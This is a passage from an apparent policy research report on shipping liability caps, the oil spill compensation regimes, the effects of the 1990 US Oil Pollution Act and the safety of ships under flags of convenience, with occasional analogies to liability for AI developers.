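The result depends on tanker owners acting together as a monopoly and holding back ships to keep prices high. Jin and Kite-Powell find that unlimited liability is best if owners compete, and their evidence suggests that they do. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 exposed owners to potentially unlimited liability, and the industry warned of disrupted oil supplies, but Jin and Kite-Powell report no significant fall in tanker supply or oil imports.

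They also leave safety spending out of the model, so the only way to reduce spills in it is to carry less oil. They leave it out because the 1990 act required double hulls, which fixed much of the level of care. This makes the mathematics manageable, but the model can't be used to estimate how much a cap would reduce spending on safety.

Even the monopoly case does not support very low caps for the worst accidents. The simulated limit is about $17,800 per ton of oil spilled. For a spill like the *Exxon Valdez*, which lost 36,000 tons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the basic limit in the 1990 act would have been only about $3,600 per ton.

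*Limited liability and investment* (Hou, 2021), a preliminary draft, does include safety. In its model, a firm chooses how safe to make its product and how much to produce. If the firm has little competition, many customers would have paid more than they do, and the firm gets nothing for this extra benefit. Yet under full liability it must pay for all the harm. It therefore chooses the right level of safety but produces too little, and it may never start if its fixed costs are high.

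Capping victims' claims at the firm's revenue acts as a subsidy paid by the victims, which raises output and reduces safety. In Hou's numerical examples, where the first unit of output is worth 7 to customers, limited liability came closest to the ideal when each accident caused damage of 5 or 6. When the damage was 11, full liability did better. Full liability also approaches the ideal as more firms compete, provided they can pay.

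Hou's argument for limited liability would apply to an AI developer whose products greatly benefit people who do not pay for them. Competition between developers would weaken the argument, but people other than customers would still benefit. A larger problem is that a government could subsidise useful products directly, without reducing what the firm pays for accidents. The argument is convincing only if such a subsidy is impractical and the harm is moderate, so it is a poor reason to cap liability for catastrophes.

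### Predictions to test

The theory makes several predictions that can be compared with shipping's record:

- Raising a cap should mainly reduce accidents that do more harm than the old cap. Owners were already liable for the full cost of smaller ones.
- It should have little effect on owners whose assets and insurance were below the old cap, unless the law also makes them buy more insurance.
- When liability rises, owners should put more ships in separate companies or leave the riskiest trades to firms with less to lose.
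- Compulsory insurance should improve equipment that insurers can inspect more than it improves training or reduces fatigue.
- If liability discourages useful shipping as much as defenders of the cap fear, higher limits should reduce the supply of ships and raise freight rates.

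## Did higher liability limits reduce oil spills?

Oil tankers provide the best test of whether raising a cap makes ships safer. Since 1990 the United States has exposed tanker owners to much more liability for spills than most other coastal countries have, and spill counts go back to the 1970s. The test is rough, because Congress changed several safety rules in the same act that raised the cap.

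### The international regime

The *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off south-west England in 1967 and spilled about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, which polluted the coasts of Britain and France. *Economic Analysis of Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (Faure and Wang, 2006) puts the damage at more than £6 million, though the claims settled for £3.8 million.

Governments responded with two treaties. Under the Civil Liability Convention of 1969, a tanker's registered owner is strictly liable for pollution damage, up to a cap that depends on the ship's tonnage. The owner is exempt in a few cases, such as an act of war or a government's failure to maintain a lighthouse. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance up to the cap, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The second treaty, in 1971, set up an international fund from which victims can claim more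 if their losses exceed the cap. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of oil a year by sea pay for the fund.

This arrangement was a compromise between industries. At the 1969 conference, countries with large merchant fleets wanted to make the cargo's owner liable, while Japan, a large oil importer, preferred the shipowner. Delegates chose the shipowner by 25 votes to 13 and strict liability by 22 to 17, and the promise of a fund from the oil industry helped win the second vote. They argued about the size of the cap but hardly debated whether to have one. They settled on a figure they thought insurers would accept, without discussing what a serious spill would cost.

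Later spills repeatedly showed that the limits were too low. Governments raised the maximum cap to 59.7 million SDR in 1992 and agreed in 2000 to raise it again, to 89.8 million. After the *Erika* spill off Brittany in 1999, the European Commission threatened to create a separate European fund. In 2003, governments agreed on an optional extra fund that brought the total available to 750 million SDR, or about $1 billion. The main fund now has 122 member states, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

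Insurers have also added a voluntary layer of compensation for small tankers. Comité Maritime International's *Highlights from the November 2024 sessions of the governing bodies* describes how it would apply to the *Terranova*, a tanker that leaked oil in 2024. Claims looked likely to exceed the owner's liability cap. If they did, the ship's P&I club would pay a further agreed amount before the fund paid anything.

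### Who the regime leaves out

Faure and Wang want to abolish the cap, largely for the reasons set out in Shavell's model. They also object to "channelling", the rule that directs claims to the registered owner and protects most other parties. Since 1992 victims have not been able to sue the ship's manager, operator or charterer under the convention, although all of them can affect the risk of a spill. The registered owner may have less control than any of them, particularly if it is a one-ship company. It can try to recover money from the others afterwards, but Faure and Wang doubt that owners often do.

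The fund does not fill this gap. An oil company's contribution depends on how much oil it receives, so a company that hires well-maintained tankers pays the same per ton as one that hires the cheapest available. The levy gives companies a slight reason to ship less oil but no reason to ship it more safely. A compensation fund for AI that charged developers according to their revenue or computing power would have a similar flaw.

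Defenders of channelling usually argue that it gets victims paid faster because they do not have to work out who was at fault. Faure and Wang reply that identifying a registered owner costs little, whereas victims can lose a great deal if they cannot sue anyone else.

Sometimes, though, nobody can identify the owner. After a spill off Tobago in 2024, the fund received 357 claims totalling $48.5 million. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reports that the fund has paid TT$44 million (roughly US$6.5 million), even though investigators still do not know who really owned the vessel, the *Gulfstream*. The tug involved escaped from arrest and "remains at large". Such cases are a good reason to have a fund, but they do not justify a cap or channelling, because a fund could pay the victims first and then pursue everyone responsible.

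Faure and Wang do not claim that the cap has caused more spills. They acknowledge that many spills cost less than the cap and that prevention now comes mainly from safety rules. They also say there are no hard data on whether liability adds to the effect of those rules.

### The American act

Exxon spent around $2 billion cleaning up the 37,000 tonnes of oil that the *Exxon Valdez* spilled in 1989 (Archer 1996, *Oil Tankers & Pollution Laws*). Amoco had paid only $85 million after the *Amoco Cadiz* spilled about six times as much off France in 1978. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act unanimously in August 1990. The House had wanted the United States to join the international treaties as well, but Congress adopted the Senate's version, which left them out.

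According to Moorman and Stone's *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, the Act raised the federal cap for tankers from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, with a minimum of $10 million for all but the smallest. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the cap rose from $15 million to $120 million. The new cap was only about twice the international cap agreed in 1992, which would have been about 43 million SDR for the same ship, or roughly $55 million at the exchange rate that Faure and Wang use.

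A bigger difference is that the American cap is much easier to break. It no longer applies if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule caused the spill, even if the person at fault was an employee or contractor. Previously, the government had to prove wilful negligence or misconduct that the owner took part in or knew about. In a 1992 study for the US Department of Energy, which Archer quotes, the Petroleum Industry Research Foundation concluded that the new exception "nullifies" the cap, because almost every spill involves a breach of some rule.

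The act also lets states impose unlimited liability. Of the 24 states with oil spill laws, 17 already did, but two federal courts had held that the 1851 Limitation Act could still cap what victims recovered under state law. Congress ended that protection for oil spills in 1990, so owners could no longer use the 1851 act to limit their liability in those 17 states.

Owners also became liable for more kinds of loss. Fishermen can recover lost income even though they do not own the fish, whereas most of the businesses that sued over the Baltimore bridge lost under the *Robins* rule. American law also allows payments for damage to the environment itself, but the international convention does not, as Wadsworth and Stovin-Bradford note in *Cost of oil spills*. Victims who cannot get paid by the owner can claim from a $1 billion federal trust fund, which Congress financed with a levy of five cents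 a barrel.

### The threatened boycott

Tanker owners warned that the act would backfire. Intertanko, the association of independent tanker owners, said responsible companies would leave American trades to "rust buckets" owned by one-ship companies with little to lose. *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* (Price, 1991) lists several large companies, including Royal Dutch/Shell, Elf, Petrofina and A.P. Moller, that barred their tankers from American ports, except for an offshore terminal in the Gulf of Mexico. Shell's ban did not affect its American subsidiary.

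The most serious threat came from insurers. To enter American waters, a tanker would need a Coast Guard certificate showing that its owner could pay up to the federal cap. The P&I clubs refused to act as guarantors because they feared that victims would sue them directly and that they would have to pay even if the owner had broken the terms of its policy. The Coast Guard assured them that a guarantor would never owe more than the sum it had guaranteed, but it could not promise the same under state laws, which were often harsher.

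The dispute lasted until weeks before the December 1994 deadline. Mobil got its certificates by creating a subsidiary to guarantee its 49 ships, which only a large and financially sound company could do. By mid-November only 110 tankers had certificates. The clubs then accepted a compromise: they would keep insuring owners against pollution, but other companies would provide the guarantees and pay if a club refused. About 500 vessels had certificates by the deadline and more than 1,000 by the end of January.

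Most of the predicted exodus never happened. Archer, who followed the dispute through the trade press from 1989 to early 1995, found that the only independent companies to leave entirely were very small or had little American business. Many owners did stop serving Maine, though. Freight rates rose slightly just after the deadline. These are reports from the act's first years rather than a statistical study, but they fit with Jin and Kite-Powell's finding that tanker supply did not fall significantly.

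However, owners did divide their fleets into one-ship companies, as the theory predicts when liability rises. The Petroleum Industry Research Foundation found that this had not lowered standards and that the tankers calling at American ports had improved. It credited closer ties between shipowners, insurers and the oil companies that hired the ships.

It is less clear whether insurance prices encouraged safety. The clubs charged every tanker an extra 32 cents per ton for each of its first ten American voyages, or half as much if it used only the offshore terminal or other approved areas. The surcharge discouraged voyages but did not distinguish between careful and careless owners. An insurance broker told Price that double hulls would not necessarily lower premiums, because underwriters were not convinced that the design reduced the risk.

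The exception to the cap for rule-breaking may have affected conduct more than the higher limits did. Exxon Shipping told Price that it was compiling a database of every federal and state rule and deciding who was responsible for complying with each. It gave both the weaker defences against liability and the new penalties as reasons. A cap that AI developers lost whenever they broke a safety rule would give them a similar reason to keep track of the rules, but it would rarely protect them if almost every accident involved a breach.

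Shipowners' threat to leave was weak because the oil had to reach American customers, and the Coast Guard could turn away any tanker without a certificate. AI developers might make the same threat, which would also be weak if regulators could keep them out of a large market. Keeping them out may be harder than stopping a tanker, because a developer can serve customers from a data centre abroad.

### Counting American spills

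*Ten years after the enactment of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (Kim, 2002) found that both the number of spills in American waters and the amount of oil spilled had fallen considerably since the act. But it did not adjust for anything else that had changed, such as the amount of oil shipped.

Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tried to make that adjustment. They had both worked at the US Coast Guard, which enforces much of the act. They counted spills from tankers and tank barges in American waters between 1976 and 2004, first those over 10,000 gallons (about 34 tonnes) and then all those over 1,000 gallons. Because these are whole numbers that are often small, they used count models, which estimate how each factor multiplies the expected number of spills:

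ln(expected spills) = b₀ + b₁(oil moved) + b₂(tankers) + b₃(average size) + b₄(oil price) + b₅A + b₆D

A is 0 up to 1990 and 1 from 1991, and D is the percentage of tankers with double hulls. If b₅ is negative, there were fewer spills after the act than the other factors would predict. The model includes the oil price because owners might take more care of a more valuable cargo. The basic version was a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Where a test rejected that assumption, a negative binomial model replaced the Poisson model.

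| Spills counted | Data | Coefficient on A | Implied change after 1990 | Coefficient on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 gallons | Annual | −0.993 | −63% | −0.019 |
| Over 1,000 gallons | Annual | −0.593 | −45% | −0.040 |
| Over 10,000 gallons | Quarterly | −1.152 | −68% | 0.507 (not significant) |
| Over 1,000 gallons | Quarterly | −0.728 | −52% | −2.683 |

The coefficient on A was highly significant in all four models. The 63 percent figure that Homan and Steiner highlight comes from e^−0.993 − 1. The coefficient on D, the double-hull share, was significant in three models. In the annual model of larger spills, a rise of ten percentage points in that share was associated with about 17 percent fewer spills. The quarterly models appear to use a different scale for the share, so their coefficients on D are not comparable with the annual ones.

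The results for the other factors were mostly as expected. In the annual models, spills rose with the amount of oil moved. In the quarterly models, they rose with the number and average size of tankers and fell when oil was more expensive.

Homan and Steiner also estimated what would have happened without the act, using a model based on the years up to 1990. For 2004, it predicted 26 spills over 10,000 gallons, compared with the five that occurred, and 94 over 1,000 gallons, compared with seven. These predictions are fragile because they extend a model with only 15 annual observations 14 years into the future. They also imply that spills would have risen, although they had generally been falling before 1990.

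The data also have gaps. Homan and Steiner had to use figures for tankers worldwide instead of tankers in American waters, and these figures exclude barges, although the spill counts include barge spills. They also lacked complete data on ships' ages. Some of the quarterly figures are annual figures spread over four quarters, so they give the quarterly models less information than the same number of separate quarterly measurements would.

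The more basic problem is that the variable A captures everything that changed from 1991 onwards. Homan and Steiner say it covers better inspections and audits as well as higher liability. The model also has no time trend, so A could reflect a gradual improvement that began long before the act. If spills had fallen steadily by about 6.6 percent a year throughout the period, the average for 1991 to 2004 would have been about 63 percent below the average for 1976 to 1990. The double-hull variable would absorb part of such a trend, but probably not all of it.

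The sizes of the spills are another reason to doubt that the higher cap caused most of the reduction. At the *Exxon Valdez*'s clean-up cost of about $54,000 per tonne, a 10,000-gallon spill would cost about $1.8 million to clean up. The old federal cap for a tanker of 50,000 gross tons was $7.5 million, so its owner was already liable for the full clean-up cost of most spills in these counts. In theory, raising the cap should have had little effect on those spills. This argument is weaker for barges, since the old cap for a small one could be as low as $125,000, and Homan and Steiner could not separate barges from tankers in their data. The act also added new kinds of damages, which made even small spills more expensive.

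If higher liability greatly changed companies' behaviour, it might also have been expensive for them. Maniloff (2018), in *An estimate of the producer cost of liability for oil spills*, looked for such a cost among oil and gas producers, some of whom the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 also made liable. Because the *Exxon Valdez* spill determined when Congress acted, Maniloff treated the act as a natural experiment to estimate how much it reduced producers' projected profits, and found no evidence of a substantial loss.

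This result undercuts claims that liability was ruinous, at least for producers. We can learn little from it about tanker owners, whose insurance premiums clearly rose. It also can't show whether liability improved safety, because the cost would be low either if precautions were cheap or if producers changed nothing.

### Spills in the rest of the world

Spills also fell steeply where owners' liability remained capped. The figures in ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) cover accidental spills of at least seven tonnes. The tanker industry set up ITOPF, which now advises on spills worldwide.

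| Period | Spills per year | Spills over 700 tonnes per year | Total oil lost (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 78.8 | 24.5 | 3,195,000 |
| 1980s | 45.4 | 9.4 | 1,175,000 |
| 1990s | 35.8 | 7.7 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 18.1 | 3.2 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 6.3 | 1.8 | 164,000 |
| 2020–2025 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 42,000 |

The number of spills fell by more than 90 percent between the 1970s and the 2010s, while the seaborne oil trade grew. The number of spills has changed little since. ITOPF warns that its records may be incomplete, but reporting of smaller spills has improved over time, which would tend to make the recorded decline smaller than the real one.

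These figures allow a rough check on Homan and Steiner's result. Worldwide, the average number of spills fell by 51 percent, from 58 a year in 1976–1990 to 29 a year in 1991–2004, and spills over 700 tonnes fell by 57 percent. Both drops are within the 45 to 68 percent range that Homan and Steiner attribute to the American act. Much of the reduction they measured may therefore have been part of a worldwide improvement.

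Some evidence suggests that spills fell more in the United States than in the rest of the world. Homan and Steiner's figures imply that US spills over 1,000 gallons fell by roughly 86 percent, from about 50 in 1990 to seven in 2004. ITOPF's worldwide count fell by 61 percent between the same two years. But annual counts are erratic, and the two sources use different minimum spill sizes.

The rest of the world is also an imperfect comparison. ITOPF's totals include American spills, and the same tankers often serve American and foreign ports, so ships improved for the American market may have made other coasts safer too. The international caps rose in the same period, and other countries adopted double-hull rules. If the American act helped cause these changes, comparing the United States with the rest of the world would understate its effect.

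The act as a whole probably reduced spills in American waters, but these studies cannot show how much of the reduction came from liability, or from the higher cap in particular. Worldwide, spills fell by nine tenths while owners' liability remained capped, though they might have fallen further without caps.

The cap matters most for very large spills, which are too rare for a useful statistical comparison. Nineteen of the 20 largest tanker spills since 1967 happened before 2000. The other, from the *Sanchi* off Shanghai in 2018, accounted for about 70 percent of the oil that tankers spilled in the 2010s.

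A more recent accident could change the totals again. The *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker under international sanctions, ran aground off Oman on 30 June 2026 carrying an estimated 800,000 barrels (roughly 110,000 tonnes) of Russian oil. That cargo was more than twice ITOPF's total for 2020–2025. By mid-August, some estimates put the slick at 2,000 square kilometres (Tabrizy, Cartier and Saul, 2026, *Two Slicks Appear in Gulf as Huge Oil Spill off Oman Threatens*).

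MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026) reports that the tanker first got into difficulty off Yemen after an apparent blast, though nobody had claimed responsibility for an attack. If it was an act of war, ITOPF would leave the spill out of its statistics, and the owner might owe nothing under the international convention.

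## Why do shipowners register abroad, and how do registries compete?

Greek owners have the world's largest merchant fleet, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag. About 5,400 fly Liberia's, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Registering a ship outside the owner's country is called flagging out, and owners do it mainly to save money.

### What an owner gains

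Shipowners who register abroad usually save the most on crew. A Chinese-flagged ship must have an all-Chinese crew, and on an American-flagged ship the officers and three quarters of the crew must be US citizens. Luo, Fan and Li, in *Flag Choice Behaviour in the World Merchant Fleet*, list no such rules for Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, so owners who register there can hire wherever wages are lowest.

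Lower taxes first drew shipowners to foreign registries. American owners used the Panamanian flag in the 1920s to avoid high US taxes, and American tax lawyers helped set up Liberia's register in 1948. Tax probably matters less today because many traditional maritime countries have cut their own rates for shipping (Mitroussi and Arghyrou, 2016, *Institutional performance and ship registration*). The paper also describes how registering abroad can reduce paperwork. Greek owners complained in 2013 that registering a ship at home took 32 signatures, while other flags advertised registration in 24 hours.

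Some owners register abroad to get lighter supervision or to hide their identity. The owner of the *Gulfstream*, the vessel in the Tobago spill, is still unidentified.

Owners also choose flags for political reasons, and a neutral flag can lose its neutrality. In January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court cancelled a Hong Kong company's concession to run two ports on the Panama Canal. China then sharply increased its inspections and detentions of Panama-flagged ships, according to Hogue, in *Big Three*. Some Chinese leasing companies would finance new ships only if the owners left the Panamanian flag. Panama's fleet shrank by 15 percent between the start of the year and September (allAfrica, *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry*, 2026). Russia is offering its flag as protection to ships that the European Union is pursuing over sanctions (The Maritime Executive, *Russia Expedites Vessel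 Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet*).

### The business of running a register

Open registries held about 4 percent of the world's tonnage in 1950. Their share rose from 21.6 to 31.1 percent during the 1970s, and in 1988 their fleet overtook that of the traditional maritime countries. By 2012 the ten largest open registries had 56.6 percent. ISL recently put the share at 55 percent, so it appears to have levelled off.

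The table uses UNCTAD's figures for 1 January 2026, before most of Panama's losses.

| Register | Capacity (million deadweight tons) | Share of world fleet | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 18% | A US-based company, overseen by the Liberia Maritime Authority |
| Panama | 350 | 14% | The Panama Maritime Authority |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 13% | International Registries Inc. provides administrative and technical support |

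Singapore and Hong Kong come next, and the top five together hold 58 percent.

Liberia's government earns little from the world's largest register. allAfrica cites an estimate of about $30 million in maritime revenue for 2026, or roughly $4,900 for each of the register's 6,167 ships. That figure is the contribution to the national budget, not the earnings of the company that runs the register. The sum still matters to a small country, and it gives the government a reason to please the shipowners it is supposed to supervise.

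Registries advertise service as well as price. Liberia's registry has 27 offices worldwide, and the Marshall Islands registry hired a specialist in gas carriers to attract more of those ships. A shipowner's customers can also influence the choice of flag, so an owner may be unable to pick the cheapest or most lenient registry. Maritime Professional's *Insights* (2013) describes a five-year tanker charter that required the owner to use the Marshall Islands flag.

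### The attempt to require a real connection

Since 1958, the law of the sea has required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but no treaty in force defines the term. The requirement does little to stop owners registering almost anywhere, as the *Saiga* and *Virginia G* rulings showed.

Governments tried to close this gap with the 1986 United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships. It would have required a flag state to make sure that its nationals owned part of its fleet or formed part of the crews, but the state could choose which, and the convention set no minimum percentage for either. Each owner would also have needed a company or a representative in the flag state, so that someone there could answer for the ship.

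The convention needed 40 states with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect, and fewer than 20 have joined. Open registries could not have blocked it alone, because other countries had far more than a quarter of the tonnage in 1986. It probably stalled because many traditional maritime states did not want it either, since their shipowners were saving money under foreign flags.

Governments are now preparing non-mandatory guidelines on ship registration through IMO's legal committee, partly to deal with fraudulent registries, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

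### Which ships leave, and for which flag

Luo and colleagues studied the flags that owners actually chose instead of asking them for their reasons. Their data covered 48,477 cargo ships of more than 400 gross tons, of which 54 percent flew a foreign flag. They treated the ship's operator as the decision-maker and assumed that operators choose whichever flag gives them the most benefit, or "utility". If V is the part of the utility that the data can explain, the chance of choosing a foreign flag is

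P(foreign) = exp(V_foreign) / [exp(V_foreign) + exp(V_national)]

A second model, a nested logit, deals with the choice among foreign flags. It divides them into a "full-open" group, such as Panama and Liberia, and a stricter "quasi-open" group, made up of the Bahamas, Cambodia, Hong Kong and Singapore. The chance of choosing flag j in group k is

P(j) = P(k) × exp(Y_j/τ) / Σ exp(Y_i/τ)

Here Y is the explained utility of a flag, the sum covers every flag in the group, and τ measures how distinct the flags in the group are from one another. If τ is 1, the grouping makes no difference. For operators from countries with traditional, closed registers, the estimates of τ were 0.65 and 0.48, so flags compete more closely within a group than across groups. Cambodia is an odd member of the stricter group, because Mitroussi and Arghyrou cite research that lists it among the newer registries with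 poor records.

A registry that raises its registration fee loses some customers, but the percentage loss is smaller than the percentage increase in the fee. If Panama raised its fee by 10 percent, an operator would be about 5.5 percent less likely to choose it. If Gibraltar, the flag most sensitive to fees, did the same, an operator would be about 8.6 percent less likely to choose it. Panama's income from registration fees would therefore rise by about 4 percent, although it would also lose the annual dues of the ships that went elsewhere. Panama's increase would make an operator 3.2 percent more likely to choose any given rival in the full-open group, but only 1.4 percent more likely to choose Hong Kong or Singapore.

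Registries probably do not compete mainly on fees. Operators whose home countries enforced the rules loosely were less likely to register abroad, which suggests that owners choose foreign flags partly for light enforcement. But operators also avoided flags that lost a high proportion of their ships. Luo and colleagues take these findings to mean that owners want flexibility without a reputation for danger.

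Their best-known finding is that operators from traditional maritime (closed-registry) countries register good ships abroad, while those from open-registry countries register poor ones abroad. They counted a ship as high quality if a member of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) had classed it. Among operators from closed-registry countries, a ship classed by Japan's Nippon Kaiji Kyokai was about 41 percentage points more likely to fly a foreign flag than one without an IACS class. Among operators from open-registry countries, a ship classed by Lloyd's Register was about 21 points less likely to fly a foreign flag than one without an IACS class.

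The first half of this finding may reflect owners' nationality more than ship quality. The two societies with the largest effects were Japanese and German, and owners from both countries use open registries heavily. In 2012, Japanese owners accounted for 46 percent of the tonnage under Panama's flag. The model adjusted for continent, income and tax rates, but not for individual countries. If ship quality explained the result, the Chinese, Korean and Italian societies should have shown a similar effect, but none did.

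The second half is harder to explain away because most of the societies showed the same pattern, though it rests on only 4,939 ships, compared with 35,614 for the closed-registry group. It also fits a simple explanation, which is that owners who already have an open registry at home gain little on tax or wages by leaving, so those who do leave may be looking for weaker supervision.

### Wages or institutions?

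Mitroussi and Arghyrou asked whether corruption and bureaucracy at home also drive owners away. They compared the 33 countries with the largest fleets in 2012, using two measures. The standard one is the share of a country's own tonnage that flies foreign flags. Their new one, net flag-out, also counts ships that arrive from abroad:

net flag-out = country's share of world ownership − its flag's share of world tonnage

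The share of tonnage that owners register abroad can differ from the net outflow because registries also attract foreign owners. Hong Kong's owners registered 36.5 percent of their tonnage elsewhere, but foreign owners registered so much there that its net outflow was −4.4 percentage points, compared with +5.1 for China.

On the standard measure, countries with higher income per person lost more of their fleets (the correlation was 0.61). No other factor tested, including the measures of corruption and ease of doing business, had a significant effect. Mitroussi and Arghyrou use income as a stand-in for crew wages, but they acknowledge that rich countries also tend to have stricter safety and labour rules, so their result cannot distinguish owners avoiding high wages from owners avoiding strict rules.

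On the net measure, countries did worse if it was hard to pay taxes or start a business there, and corruption appeared to matter in combination with these. This evidence is weaker because the analysis tried an overall business index and its ten components one at a time, then built a final model from the few that worked, all with 33 observations. The tax index is also based on an ordinary medium-sized company, whereas most ocean-going ships now come under special shipping taxes.

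### How traditional maritime states responded

Some governments opened a second register with looser rules alongside their ordinary one. Luo and colleagues score each register's rules from 1 (no requirement) to 5 (strictest). Norway's ordinary register gets a 4 for both ownership and crew nationality, while its second register, the Norwegian International Ship Register, gets a 1 for both, the same as Panama. Denmark and France also created second registers.

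Many governments also adopted a tonnage tax, which taxes a company on the size of its ships instead of its profits. The bill is predictable and much lower than ordinary corporation tax in a profitable year. Others relaxed the crewing rules on their main register. Greece did so in 2007, and the tonnage under its flag rose afterwards, though it has recently been falling again.

These changes brought back national owners and also attracted foreign ones. Between 2007 and 2012, the foreign-owned share of tonnage rose from 56 to 89 percent under the British flag and from 17 to 38 percent under the American one. As a result, the distinction between national flags and flags of convenience has become much less clear. But looser rules did not always raise the foreign share, which fell from 39 to 18 percent under Norway's second register.

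### Race to the bottom, or better service?

Traditional maritime states copied the open registries' terms on tax and crew nationality to keep their ships, so there was clearly a race on those terms. Those states lost revenue and seafaring jobs as a result, but ships did not necessarily become less safe. Governments competing for AI developers might likewise cut taxes without weakening safety rules, so low taxes alone would be poor evidence of a race to the bottom on safety.

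On safety, the largest open registries have a good case that they compete on quality. In January 2026 the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, gave each of the five largest at most one negative mark out of 19 (*MarineLink's ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table*). i-law's *Ship Registration*, a legal textbook chapter, calls their bad name "a historic reputation without foundation". Owners of new ships also favour Liberia, the leading registry, which attracted 28 percent of new tonnage over two years. Its ships average 12.6 years old, compared with 19.5 for Panama's.

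But a registry full of new ships will look safe even if it supervises them badly. The market may also have split, with large registries competing for good ships and small ones taking whatever the large ones refuse. The poor-quality ships that Luo and colleagues found leaving open-registry countries would be consistent with such a split.

Following individual ships after a registry changes its rules would give better evidence. Panama provided an opportunity in 2025, when it stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old after finding that older ships accounted for more than 70 percent of its detentions, according to Lloyd's List. Competition is raising standards if the ships Panama turns away improve in order to find another good flag. If they go to a lenient register and deteriorate, Panama's record will improve but shipping will be no safer. It would also help to know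 whether other registries relaxed their rules to attract these ships, since registries are racing only if they respond to one another. Panama's total tonnage is not enough to tell, because the dispute with China drove away ships of every kind.

The US Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates competition in American sea trade, has already criticised flags of convenience but has yet to announce any findings or penalties. In May 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether foreign registration practices harm that trade, and described some countries as being in a "race to the bottom" (*gCaptain's U.S. FMC Launches Investigation into Flags of Convenience Amid Growing Safety Concerns*). The public had until 20 August 2025 to comment. In *Testimony of Chairman DiBella Before Congress*, DiBella (2026) blamed a lack of accountability under these flags for lower safety standards, but reported only that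 the commission was reviewing the comments and deciding what to do next.

In a separate inquiry, the commission found that Spain had turned American ships away from its ports, and proposed charging every Spanish-flagged ship $200,000 per voyage (MarineLink, *FMC Proposes Remedies to Counteract Unfavorable Spanish Shipping Conditions*, 2026). A similar fee on ships from a lenient registry could drive away many of the registry's customers. But owners could avoid the fee just by changing flag, so the fee would put more pressure on the registry than on the owners of bad ships.

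## Were ships under flags of convenience less safe?

Between 1985 and 1999, ships under flags of convenience were lost to accidents at about twice the rate of ships under traditional maritime flags. Loss rates varied widely between registries. Liberia's was no higher than the traditional average, while Malta's was almost five times as high. It is much harder to establish how much of the gap the flags themselves caused.

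### Losses and deaths by flag

The loss rates come from O'Keefe's research paper for Statistics Canada, *Evolution of the deep-sea fleet that supports Canada's international trade*. O'Keefe used Lloyd's Register data on total losses, meaning ships that an accident destroyed or left fit only for scrap. The data cover powered ships of at least 100 gross tons, including ferries and fishing boats. O'Keefe compared 23 flags of convenience with 15 traditional maritime nations, whose average is 1.0 in the table.

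| Flag | Rate of ships lost | Rate of tonnage lost |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Honduras | 4.8 | 14.3 |
| St Vincent | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| Cyprus | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Panama | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Bahamas | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Liberia | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Turkey (traditional) | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| Greece (traditional) | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Some traditional flags also had poor records. Turkey lost ships about as often as Panama did, and Greece did slightly worse than the Bahamas.

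Liberia's loss rates by number of ships and by tonnage look inconsistent. O'Keefe attributes the higher tonnage rate to the large size of Liberian ships, but size alone cannot explain it, because a fleet of uniformly large ships would lose the same share of its tonnage as of its ships. Traditional flags' losses must have been more concentrated among their smaller ships. Liberia therefore probably lost a larger share of its large ships than traditional flags did.

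Lloyd's Register published separate loss figures for only seven of the 23 flags of convenience, though these seven had more than 80 percent of the group's ships. Leaving out the other 16 probably makes the group's loss rate look too low. Early counts also missed many accidents. Lloyd's Register first reported 179 losses for 1996 and later raised the figure to 255. O'Keefe used revised figures like this one.

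In *Who is safe and who is at risk*, Li and Wonham (1999) examined total losses over 20 years in 36 of the world's main fleets. They too found that open-registry ships tended to be substandard, although some open registries had acceptable records. But developing maritime countries as a group had a better record than developed ones, so it is hard to blame the open registries' losses simply on the poverty of the countries that run them.

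Total losses are rare, so *Flag states and safety* (Alderton and Winchester, 2002) also counted less serious accidents. It covered 3,194 accidents to cargo ships from 1997 to 1999 and divided each flag's annual count by the size of its non-fishing fleet. Flags of convenience had a worse record than national flags. They also did worse than the second registers of traditional maritime states, but this difference was not statistically significant. The worst records tended to belong to the newer, faster-growing flags of convenience. Alderton and Winchester blamed this on registries being run largely for profit.

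Their work was linked to a project sponsored by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a union body that campaigns against flags of convenience. But *Shipping casualties and loss of life in UK merchant shipping* (Roberts, Marlow and Jaremin, 2012), which covers a much longer period, had similar findings. It compared the British flag, five British second registers and six foreign flags that British companies often used. From 1970 to 2005, rates of accidents and crew deaths fell under the British flag, in the second registers and in the older flags of convenience, but not in newer ones such as Belize and St Vincent.

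However, the two studies disagree about which registries are new. Alderton and Winchester class St Vincent as old. They class Gibraltar and the Cayman Islands as new, while Roberts and colleagues treat them as British second registers. Rapid growth may be a better warning sign than a registry's age.

Some of the improvement under the British flag may also have come from danger shifting to ships under other flags. *Causes and circumstances of maritime casualties and crew fatalities* covers 362 accidents that killed 2,760 crew in British shipping between 1925 and 2017, excluding the war years. As accidents and deaths fell from the 1980s, they rose proportionately among British seafarers working on open-register ships.

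Nobody has good figures for all the deaths on ships under flags of convenience. *Occupational mortality amongst British merchant seafarers* describes a survey of the authorities in nine flag-of-convenience states about the number of lives lost at sea from 1990 to 1994. None of the authorities gave an adequate answer.

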